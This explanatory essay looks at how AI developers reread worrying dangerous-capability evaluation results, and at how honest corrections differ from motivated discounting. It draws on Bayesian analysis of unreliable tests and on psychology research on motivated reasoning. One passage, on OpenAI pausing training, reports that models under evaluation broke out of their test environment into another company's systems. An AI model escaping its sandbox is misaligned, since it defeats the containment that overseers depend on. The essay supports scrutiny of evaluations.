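# How to tell an honest correction of an AI evaluation result from motivated discounting

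## What happens when a worrying test result is reread

Companies that build advanced AI models run *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that would make serious harm easier, such as troubleshooting laboratory work on a dangerous virus or turning an unknown flaw in a web browser into a working attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, not merely because it is impressive. Whether it does so depends on who would use the model and what that person could already do without it.

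A *reassuring result* suggests that the model lacks the dangerous ability being tested, and a *concerning result* suggests that it has it. After a concerning result, the developer's staff may reexamine the test and decide that it was flawed or shows less than it seemed to. They are sometimes right, but sometimes nobody would have mentioned the flaw if the score had been lower. Outsiders mostly see the end of this process, as a few sentences in the *system card*, the report of test results and conclusions that a developer publishes with a model.

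### From a score to a judgement

A worrying result matters mainly because of *thresholds*, the levels of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve companies with safety policies. Most of these companies set thresholds and compare test results with them. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

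The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how Anthropic turns a score into a judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons of catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.

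For CB-1, Anthropic reported three automated tests. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and the company regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past DNA suppliers' screening, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, when even "low concern" required all ten. Several of these scores come from a *helpful-only model*, a version trained without most refusals, because refusals hide what a model can do. From these mixed results, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards.

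By contrast, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, although the model had passed some of the marks that Anthropic set for the relevant automated tests. On one of them, a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences, it did better than at least three quarters of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic gave more weight to experts who had worked with the model and found that it made mistakes only a specialist would catch and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic then restricted access to sensitive biology research anyway.

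A score above a cutoff does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not specify in great detail beforehand which tests will decide the matter, and it gives the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy the final say on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic called the CB-2 verdict for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a different threshold, for AI that automates AI research, took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

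Outside readers have noticed the same thing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the next system card in the series, described such assessments as "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold. He still thought most of the decisions, including this one, were good. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also supported Anthropic's verdict but criticised its reliance on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. Such judgement is probably unavoidable because the tests are so far from real-world conditions, but it means that rereading a worrying score can change the outcome.

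That outcome can affect whether a model is deployed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the upper threshold, it requires safeguards during development too. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

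OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on August 7 that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and that from then on it monitored every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI estimated the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing involved. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, reports that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, that the company had delayed parts of its development and release, and that at first only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, partly because of the threshold and partly because models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

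A developer can also restrict release by offering two versions of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everybody, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply.

Developers lose money and customers when a model is delayed or restricted, so they have a reason to prefer low scores. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology tests of eight developers and pointed to this incentive to under-report or to test too little. They also found that the published descriptions of most tests had too little detail for readers to do much more than take the results on trust. The incentive isn't evidence that any developer acted on it, but it is a reason to want some way of checking.

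### Four things a developer can revise

"We have revised our assessment" can mean at least four different things.

A developer can revise the data, meaning the recorded answers and their marks. A grading program may have a bug, or an answer key may contain mistakes. Anthropic says the automatic grader for its DNA-screening test may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never yield a working virus, so the errors could push a score in either direction. Routine updates can also change scores. When Anthropic changed the software for its virology questions, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both remained far above the expert average, and Anthropic treated the differences as meaningless for CB-1.

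A developer can also leave the grading unchanged and revise what the score means. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that any inference from a test to the world assumes that the test tasks are a good proxy for the real ones, which they may not be. Answering a multiple-choice question is easier than dealing with a failing experiment, so Ho and Berg regard low scores on biology question sets as a good sign and high scores as highly ambiguous. But a test can also understate what a model can do, because, as Barnett and Thiergart stress, people outside the laboratory may get more out of the model than its testers did. A developer who mentions only the ways the test was too easy leaves out the reasons the score may be too low.

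Rereading Astra's test result did not remove the worry. The model scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did well on that too, and OpenAI later declared the model Critical.

A developer can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was constant or slowing. Such a revision does not change any model's test results, but it can change whether those results count as crossing the threshold.

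Finally, a developer can leave the data, the interpretation and the threshold unchanged but decide to do more or less in response. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not established that the model needed stricter safeguards, but it turned them on because it could not clearly rule out the need. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified.

Changes to thresholds and decisions raise policy questions about how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it. Changes to the data or to the meaning of a score are claims about evidence, which can be right or wrong under any policy. The focus here is on these claims about evidence, but they can also serve as a substitute for policy changes. A developer who would be embarrassed to raise a threshold in public can get much the same effect by deciding that the score did not mean what it seemed to.

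### Correction and motivated discounting

A *correction* is a change to a result, or to its interpretation, that a real flaw in the test justifies. *Motivated discounting* is giving a result too little weight, knowingly or not, because its consequences are unwelcome. How much weight a flawed result still deserves is a question for probability theory, and it is seldom zero. A real flaw can therefore justify part of a discount while the wish for a different result accounts for the rest.

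The word "motivated" describes how someone reached a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. A team that badly wants its model to be harmless, and decides too quickly that it is, may still be right. Exposing the motive therefore doesn't refute the conclusion, but it gives readers less reason to rely on the team's word.

The word also doesn't imply bad faith. An engineer may believe her criticism of a test, and all of it may be accurate, even though she would never have written it about a test with a welcome result. This is *selective scrutiny*, looking for flaws in one kind of result but not the other. Psychologists have studied it in experiments with people who had no intention of deceiving anyone, so asking the engineer whether she is sincere won't reveal it.

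### One answer key, two histories

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 multiple-choice questions about handling viruses, and has announced that it will apply stricter safeguards if the model scores 62 or more. The model scores 64. Staff then discover that eight entries in the answer key are wrong. On five of these questions, the model had chosen the same wrong option as the key and got a point it had not earned. On one, it had chosen the right option and lost a point. On the other two, its answers were wrong under both the original and corrected keys. The corrected score is 64 − 5 + 1 = 60, which is below the threshold.

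All of that holds in both of the histories that follow.

In one of them, two virologists began checking the whole answer key a week before anyone ran the new model, because the key's author had written it in a hurry. They worked without seeing any model's answers. Once they had finished their list of eight errors, the staff regraded every model that had ever taken the test. The staff also reported that last year's model, released with ordinary safeguards after scoring 61, rose to 63. They treated the new model's 60 as a score two questions short of the line on an imperfect test, and kept the stricter safeguards on until they had tried the model on a fresh set of questions.

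In the other history, nobody thought about the answer key until the score came in, nine days before the launch. A manager asked the team to confirm that the result was real. They ran the model again with different settings, and it passed again. They searched for leaked questions and found none. Then somebody opened the answer key, which nobody would have done if the model had scored 58, and found the eight errors, to general relief. The staff worked out the new score but did not regrade last year's model. They decided that they could not learn much from a test with so many mistakes in any case, and set the result aside. The launch went ahead on the planned day with ordinary safeguards.

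The figure of 60 is correct in both histories. The eight errors justify a reduction of four points, and perhaps some extra doubt about the other 92 questions until someone has checked them. They don't justify discarding the test, which the team with the launch date did because the date was close. No one on that team lied, and they may even be right that the model can't help anybody with a virus.

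Either developer could also print the same accurate sentence in its system card: staff found errors in the answer key, and the corrected score fell below the threshold. A reader who had only that sentence could not tell which history lay behind it, and a complete list of the eight errors would be no help. The differences are all in what people did before and after they found the flaw. They suggest five marks of an honest correction, each of which is so far only a claim to be tested:

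1. People can establish the flaw without appealing to the score, as the virologists did with the key.
2. The developer makes the same repair to its reassuring results, even when that turns one of them into a concerning result.
3. Once the flaw is gone, the developer repeats the test and reports what comes out.
4. The flaw came to light before the score did, or at any rate before the developer had decided to deploy the model.
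5. People outside the developer, with access to the test and nothing to gain from the release, confirm that the flaw is real and that it is large enough to matter.

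## How much a flaw in a test should change our view of its result

In the story of the virus questions, regrading showed exactly how the wrong entries in the answer key had changed the model's score. It could not show how far to trust the rest of the test, or how much a score on a hastily written test should worry anyone. Probability theory can deal with these questions of degree if somebody supplies a few numbers, and most of the dispute about this approach is about where the numbers come from.

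### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model either has a dangerous capability or lacks it. The test has only two outcomes, a concerning pass or a reassuring fail. The *prior* is the probability staff assign to the model having the capability before they see the outcome, and the *posterior* is the probability they should assign afterwards.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it.

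If a capable model passes a sound test with probability *a* = 0.9 and an incapable one passes with probability *b* = 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 9. With a prior probability of 0.2 that the model is capable, a pass raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, which gives a posterior probability of about 0.69.

But nobody is ever certain that a test is sound. Let *r* be the probability that it is, and suppose for now that a flawed test is useless, so that any model passes it with the same probability *c*, capable or not. A capable model can then pass in two ways. Either the test is sound and the model earns its pass, which has probability *ra*, or the test is flawed and the model gets through regardless, which has probability (1 − *r*)*c*. The same goes for an incapable model, with *b* in place of *a*. The likelihood ratio of a pass becomes:

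(ra + (1 − r)c) / (rb + (1 − r)c)

With *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9, the ratio is (0.81 + 0.05) / (0.09 + 0.05), or about 6.1, and the posterior is 0.61. If the staff trust the test much less, at *r* = 0.3, the ratio is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, and the posterior is 0.29. At *r* = 0, the numerator and denominator both equal *c*, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior is 0.2, the same as the prior.

| Probability that the test is sound (*r*) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a pass | Probability of the capability after a pass | Probability of the capability after a fail |
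|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) derives the same formula for scientific instruments in general. It models an unreliable instrument as a randomiser, which reports a positive result with a fixed probability whatever the facts are.

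The value of *c*, the chance that a flawed test passes the model, matters as much as *r*, the chance that the test is flawed, although people who criticise a test seldom mention it. A flaw weakens a pass only if it tends to produce passes. Leaked answers do, whereas a sandbox that crashes half the time mostly produces fails. If a flawed test would pass a model only one time in ten, a 10% chance of a flaw lowers the likelihood ratio only from 9 to 8.2. So the criticism that a test may be flawed is incomplete unless it includes how often a model would pass because of the flaw.

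### A void result leaves the prior where it was

The bottom row of the table shows the largest effect that a flaw of this kind can have. If a test turns out to be worthless, the staff should return to what they believed before it, and they have no grounds for a more comfortable belief. Discarding a pass therefore leaves the probability of the capability at 0.2, whereas a fail on a test that they trusted at 0.9 would have lowered it to 0.04. Anyone who discards a pass and then carries on as if the model had failed is understating the probability by a factor of five.

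The team with the launch date made this mistake when it treated a lack of evidence for the capability as evidence against it. Whether a probability of 0.2 is low enough to launch is a policy question, but the developer presumably ran the test to learn more before deciding. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in response to this kind of remaining uncertainty.

"Prior" here means what the staff believed just before this test, given everything else they knew. If three other tests had already raised their probability to 0.5, voiding a fourth returns it to 0.5, not to whatever it was before the model existed.

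Few real flaws make a test worthless, though. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau lists as a limitation of Bovens and Hartmann's model that it treats unreliable sources as randomisers, whose reports don't depend on the truth. Suppose a test is certainly flawed because its questions are too easy, and 80% of capable models pass it along with 40% of incapable ones. A pass still has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that a model is capable from 0.2 to 0.33. In the formula, this means using one value of *c* for capable models and another for incapable ones.

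Some flaws make a pass stronger evidence of capability. Suppose a necessary software tool was missing from the test environment, so that only 30% of capable models and 2% of incapable ones would pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 15, and the posterior probability of capability is 0.79, higher than for the sound test. A developer's report of a flaw is therefore not enough reason to worry less, because the effect depends on how the flaw changes the pass rates of capable and incapable models.

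### When the result itself casts doubt on the test

Engineers sometimes reason that a score is so implausible that something must be wrong with the test, and this can be good reasoning. With the numbers above, a model passes a sound test with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a flawed one with probability 0.5. A pass is about half as likely if the test is sound as if it is flawed, so seeing one should lower the staff's trust in the test from 0.90 to about 0.82. In an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Osimani and Landes point out that when we are unsure of a source's quality, we use its evidence to revise our beliefs about the source as well as about the hypothesis.

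The effect can be much larger. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1 gets a positive report from an instrument that has only a 0.26 chance of being reliable. After the report, the probability that the instrument is reliable falls to about 0.07, and the probability of the hypothesis rises only to about 0.16.

A developer who sees a shocking score may suspect the test partly because the score is shocking, but a pass should lower trust in the test only if it was less likely on a sound test than on a flawed one. Had the prior for the capability been 0.5, a model would have passed a sound test half the time, as often as a flawed one, and the pass would not have changed trust in the test. With a prior above 0.5, a pass makes the test *more* credible. Even if any model would pass the flawed version, so that *c* = 1, trust falls only from 0.90 to 0.70,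 and the posterior for the capability is still 0.54. Surprise alone therefore cannot bring a team that trusted its test at 0.9 back to its prior of 0.2 for the capability. To lower the posterior further, the team has to find something else wrong with the test.

It is also easy to count the surprise twice. The posterior of 0.61 already allows for the possibility that the pass came from a flaw. Suppose an analyst notes that trust in the test has fallen to 0.82, puts this figure back into the formula as *r*, and recalculates using the same pass. The posterior falls to 0.55. Doing this ten times lowers it to 0.20, although nobody has learned anything since the score came in. In a meeting, this would look like people returning to an odd result and trusting it a little less each time, rather than like a mistake in arithmetic.

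Several passes can also make us suspect that the grader is broken. Bovens and Hartmann proved that when an instrument that may be unreliable gives positive reports about two different consequences of a hypothesis, the second report sometimes lowers the probability of the hypothesis. For example, two tasks might be so hard that a capable model passes each only 30% of the time, and an incapable one 5%. The same automatic grader marks both tasks. It has a 50% chance of being broken, and if it is broken, it passes 80% of all answers, right or wrong. One pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 0.20 to 0.24. A pass on the other task then lowers it to 0.22, because two passes on such hard tasks suggest a broken grader more strongly than a capable model.

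Bovens and Hartmann found the effect most widespread when trust in the instrument is low, a positive result is improbable even if the hypothesis is true, and a broken instrument usually gives positive reports. It can also occur when trust is high. If the same grader had a 0.9 chance of working, the first pass would raise the probability of the capability to 0.41 and the second would lower it to 0.35. But the effect is far from universal. With the earlier numbers (*r* = 0.9, *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.5), a pass on another task marked the same way would raise the probability from 0.61 to 0.85. A developer who says a string of passes makes the test look suspicious may be right, but would have to show that the situation resembles the case of the broken grader.

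### Which assumption takes the blame

Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists rarely derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and nothing is interfering. If the prediction fails, they can deduce that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Here the hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability, and the auxiliary assumption is that the test is sound. If both are true, the model will very probably fail. It passes, so the staff have to decide how much to doubt each.

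If the problem has no solution, as one influential view holds, anybody can protect a favourite theory forever by blaming the auxiliary assumptions. Gershman (2019) points out that psychologists usually regard this habit as a flaw in human reasoning, but that it has also led to discoveries. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They were right, and the missing planet was Neptune.

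Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, restated his 1979 analysis of another episode from astronomy that at first sight looks like motivated discounting. Laplace calculated from Newton's theory how fast the moon's motion should appear to be speeding up. His answer agreed with observation, and astronomers counted this as a triumph for Newton. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer fitted. Astronomers now treated the same observations as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other disturbances of the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

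Dorling argued that this was rational. He supposed that a typical astronomer gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and thought that only about 2% of rivals to Newton's theory would predict the observed effect if nothing were disturbing the earth's rotation. On these figures, the theory's probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary assumption's falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

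Dorling showed that the theory survived mostly because the rival theories could not explain the observation either, not because it was more probable at the start. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. The theory loses more probability when its rivals explain the observation easily. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as one would expect from most rival theories, so the failure counted heavily against Marx's theory.

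When an AI model passes a test, the alternative to "the model lacks the capability" is "the model has it", which explains the pass very well. This makes the case much closer to the Marx example than to the moon example. With the figures used here, a pass lowers the belief that the model lacks the capability from 0.8 to 0.39, but lowers the belief that the test is sound only from 0.9 to 0.82. Astronomers could keep Newton's theory by blaming the tides because there was little else to blame, whereas a developer who blames the test ignores an explanation that fits the result at least as well.

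Strevens (2001) thought that the standard Bayesian treatment begged the question against people who say that the Duhem problem has no solution, and he proposed another. He asked what we should believe about a theory T and an auxiliary A if we learned only that they are not both true. If the two are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the probability of the other, the answer is:

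P(T, given that T and A are not both true) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

Whichever of the two propositions was more probable beforehand therefore loses proportionally less probability. This result doesn't require estimates of how well the rival theories explain the evidence. Fitelson and Waterman (2005) objected that the simplification behind it is much stronger than it looks, since we normally learn more from a failed prediction than that two propositions are not both true. Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the pair.

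Strevens's formula and Dorling's full calculation can give very different results. With Dorling's original figures, the formula lowers the probability of the theory to 0.78 and of the auxiliary to 0.13, which agrees in direction with the full calculation. With the starting probabilities reversed, the formula gives the theory 0.13 and the auxiliary 0.78, while the full calculation gives them 0.56 and 0.067, so most of the blame falls on the theory under the formula but on the auxiliary under the full calculation. Strevens may well be right that the part he isolated deserves its own study. But a developer has to act on everything the score indicates, so it needs the full calculation, including how probable the score is under each explanation. Having been more confident that the model was harmless than that the test was sound isn't enough to settle which to blame.

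All of these calculations assume that the hypothesis and the auxiliary are independent. Bovens and Hartmann warn that in practice the two are often closely linked, which can shift the answer in either direction. In a company, this could happen if people judge the test unsound largely because they are sure the model could not have passed it. Their low value of *r* then reflects their prior, so the formula counts the same opinion twice.

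### Why every possible pass limits every possible fail

So far the calculations have started from a result. Looking at both possible results before the test gives a further rule, which is useful for catching a biased reading. The model may have the capability and pass, or have the capability and fail, and there is no other way for it to have the capability. Writing H for "the model has the capability", we get:

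P(H) = P(H, given a pass) × P(pass) + P(H, given a fail) × P(fail)

The prior is therefore the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the result that leads to it. With *r* = 0.9, the weighted average of the posteriors in the table is 0.61 × 0.28 + 0.04 × 0.72, or 0.2 after rounding.

Thinking about evidence that has not yet arrived should not change a belief. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this rule with an example equivalent to tossing a coin. An analyst begins undecided between two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it has some unknown bias. After five heads in a row, the probability of a bias is about 0.84. The probability that the next toss is a head is now 0.80, and another head would raise the probability of a bias to 0.90. The analyst should not adopt that higher figure yet, because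 there is also a 0.20 chance of a tail, which would cut the probability of a bias to 0.60. Weighted by their chances, the possible rise and fall cancel out, so the probability should stay at 0.84 until the coin is tossed again.

Yudkowsky (2007) named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and many people in AI safety know it by that name. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Under the rule, if a wicked life makes guilt more probable, a good life has to make it less probable. Yudkowsky adds that in any single trial one hears only half of the argument. Readers of a system card have the same problem, because they see how the developer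 interpreted a pass but have to guess how it would have interpreted a fail.

If a test has two possible outcomes and a pass would not have raised concern at all, a fail could not have lowered it. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the prior, so if the posterior after a pass equals the prior, the posterior after a fail must equal it too. With many possible scores, if a low score lowers concern, at least one other score has to raise it. Whether a test is about influence campaigns or viruses, a developer can't treat it as good evidence when the model fails and as no evidence when it passes.

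In a *one-sided test*, low scores are strong evidence of inability but high scores are weaker evidence of ability, or the reverse. Ho and Berg describe such a test when they read low scores on biology question sets as a good sign and high scores as ambiguous. Suppose that before the test, the probability that a model has the capability is 0.2, and that a capable model passes with probability 0.99 and an incapable one with probability 0.5. A fail lowers the probability of the capability to about 0.005, while a pass raises it only to 0.33. These unequal changes are consistent because a pass is the more likely result. "Ambiguous" can therefore mean that a high score raises concern only a little, but if low scores reduce concern, high scores must raise it somewhat.

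The rule also lets us measure the bias of a team that breaks it. Suppose a team starts at 0.2. If the model fails the test, the team trusts the test at 0.9 and lowers its estimate to 0.04. If the model passes, the team declares the test void and stays at 0.2. Before the test, the team can expect its estimate to average about 0.085 afterward, because the result can make it less worried but not more. If this plan were legitimate, the team could lower its estimate to 0.085 without running the test.

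### Who chooses the numbers

The main objection to this calculation is that *r*, *a*, *b*, *c* and the prior are guesses, and a motivated analyst can choose them. Suppose an analyst with a launch date sets the prior at 0.05, the chance that the test is sound at 0.5, and the chance of passing a flawed test at 0.9. With *a* and *b* as before, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and the posterior is about 0.09 instead of 0.61. None of these numbers is absurd, and the arithmetic makes the conclusion look more rigorous than it is.

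Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, criticizes Dorling's solution to the Duhem problem by comparing it to a homework problem in which the student already has the answer and has to find probabilities that lead to it. Someone who swapped the advantages Dorling gave the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis would reach the opposite verdict by the same method. In her view, the Duhem problem comes back as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

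Mayo is right that the formula cannot supply its own inputs. She also distinguishes having positive grounds to think an auxiliary hypothesis is false from being unable to rule out an error in it. Dorling's posterior of 0.003 for the auxiliary treats the moon's odd behaviour as positive grounds. In Mayo's view, the observation alone showed only that nobody could yet rule out an error. A developer makes a similar leap if it goes from "we cannot exclude a problem with the test" to "there was a problem with the test".

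Mayo's own remedy is to withhold the verdict on a theory after a failed prediction until the auxiliary hypothesis has passed a severe test of its own. This is a reasonable rule for astronomers, who could wait. It is less suitable for a company about to release a model, which has to decide whether to release it even if the verdict is suspended. The rule would also make poorly checked tests attractive to a developer that wants no bad news, since a fail on such a test would not establish anything. A pass would not establish anything either, so a developer that followed Mayo consistently could not use the test to reassure the public.

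Some of the numbers can be measured instead of guessed. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, which means trying an instrument on cases where the answer is already known, such as a dating technique on artefacts with their dates carved into them. The staff can calibrate their test on older models that clearly lack the capability. By the launch-date analyst's numbers, such models should pass about 10% of the time if the test is sound and about 90% of the time if it is flawed, so running twenty of them would nearly settle whether it is flawed. Measuring *a* is harder because it requires models or people known to have the dangerous ability. The prior is the hardest to measure, but the developer can report the likelihood ratio separately and let readers apply it to their own priors. With a ratio of 6.1, a reader who started at 0.05 moves to 0.24, and one who started at 0.5 moves to 0.86.

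It also helps to work backwards and ask what one would have to believe to reach the convenient conclusion. Dorling insisted that his results should survive reasonable changes in the figures, and the same check works here. With the prior at 0.2 and *a*, *b* and *c* as in the table, a pass leaves the probability of the capability below a quarter only if *r* is below about 0.18. Anyone who says that such a pass changed little must therefore believe the test was more than 80% likely to be worthless. That may be true of a particular test, but it is a strong claim, and pointing out that the test had some problems does not establish it.

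The best reply to the objection is that the numbers are much harder to abuse if the developer states them before the result. An analyst who foresees a pass can still write down a low prior and a high *c* in advance, and those figures will be just as biased. But outsiders can then see the choice and argue with it before anyone knows whom it will favour, and the developer has committed itself to what a fail would mean as well as a pass. If a team writes *r* = 0.9 in June and *r* = 0.3 in July, with only a pass in between, anyone can work out that the pass lowers *r* only to 0.82 and ask the team to explain the rest of the fall.

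## Looking harder at unwelcome results than at welcome ones

A developer that says how much it trusts a test before seeing the score can still decide afterwards how hard to look for flaws in it. If staff look only when a result is bad, they can bias the overall set of results even if every flaw they find is real, because they correct the errors that raised false alarms and leave the ones that gave false reassurance.

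Nobody has time to check everything equally, so uneven checking can be rational. It becomes irrational if people look for mistakes where they would like to find them, rather than where mistakes are likely or would have serious consequences. It is also irrational if they forget, when they weigh the evidence, that they searched one side harder than the other, which can happen even when they had an excellent reason to search unevenly.

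### How people treat evidence they dislike

Psychologists call the wider habit motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes it as being more likely to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion. The students saw the results first, then read about the methods and criticisms of both studies, and rated each study on a scale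 from −8 to 8.

Students who supported the death penalty rated how well the researchers had done their work at 1.5 for the study that found deterrence and −1.6 for the other study. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. All the students received criticisms of both studies, so they didn't have to invent objections. They differed in how much weight they gave the criticisms.

The students also reported how each study had changed their attitude. When they had seen only the results, both sides said they had moved a little towards each study's finding, even when it was unwelcome. After reading the criticisms, supporters said the study they disliked had left them 0.7 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said the study they disliked had left them 0.9 points more against it.

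The uneven ratings have held up better than this last finding. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. Their participants also reported moving apart on capital punishment. But people are bad at judging how their own opinions have changed, and researchers who measured attitudes before and after the reading have generally not found the two sides moving apart. According to *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, actual polarisation does occur but is infrequent.

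When researchers repeated the 1979 procedure online in 2014 with 118 people, supporters rated the study they welcomed as 3.2 points better conducted than the unwelcome one, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points better. The original gaps were 3.1 and 1.8. Unlike in the original, the researchers also randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against, and both sides' views moved in the direction of the evidence. It seems that people can mark down a study they dislike and still learn from it. If AI developers respond the same way, those motivated to discount a worrying score will take it too lightly, but probably won't become more convinced that the model is harmless.

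Ditto and Lopez (1992) found that people took longer to accept unwelcome results. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some participants believed that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who were hoping for green stared at it much longer before they accepted the result. In another experiment, participants read damning information about a student one card at a time and could stop once they had made up their minds. They turned over more cards if they liked him.

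These people kept the question open while the answer was unwelcome and closed it once the answer suited them, which they could do without misjudging any argument. The team with the launch date did the same with its virus questions.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how people can look harder at unwelcome results and still feel fair-minded. In her account, people keep a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. But what they want to believe influences which facts, memories and rules of inference come to mind as they build that case. They don't notice that they would have thought of other facts if they had wanted the opposite conclusion, so they have an "illusion of objectivity".

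One of the experiments that Kunda reviews, by Klein and Kunda (1989), closely resembles capability testing. Participants watched someone get a perfect score on a history task, after being randomly assigned to expect him as either a partner or an opponent. Those who expected an opponent, and so presumably hoped that he was not very good, rated his ability lower. They also thought that the average student would do better at the task and that luck played a larger part in it. People often raise similar objections to a worrying evaluation result, saying that the test was easy or the score partly a fluke. The participants who expected an opponent still rated him above average, because a perfect score limited how far they could discount his ability.

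It is harder to show that the doubt comes from a wish rather than an earlier belief. Kunda tried to separate the two with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot did not share this scepticism, as they should have if heavy consumers simply knew of reasons to think caffeine safe. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

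Kunda also cites work by Tetlock in which people with no stake in the answer reasoned more carefully when they expected to have to justify their judgements, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. If the same holds for people who do have a stake, asking a team to be especially careful after it has seen the score will not help much.

### Surprise as a reason to check

The students in the death-penalty experiment can reasonably be defended. Koehler (1993) had parapsychologists and sceptics judge research reports on extrasensory perception, and both groups rated reports that agreed with them higher. He argued that this is not necessarily a fault. If someone has good reason to think a claim is false, and good studies usually get the right answer, then a study that supports the claim is more likely than most to be flawed. Engineers reason the same way when they trust a test less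 because it gave an implausible score.

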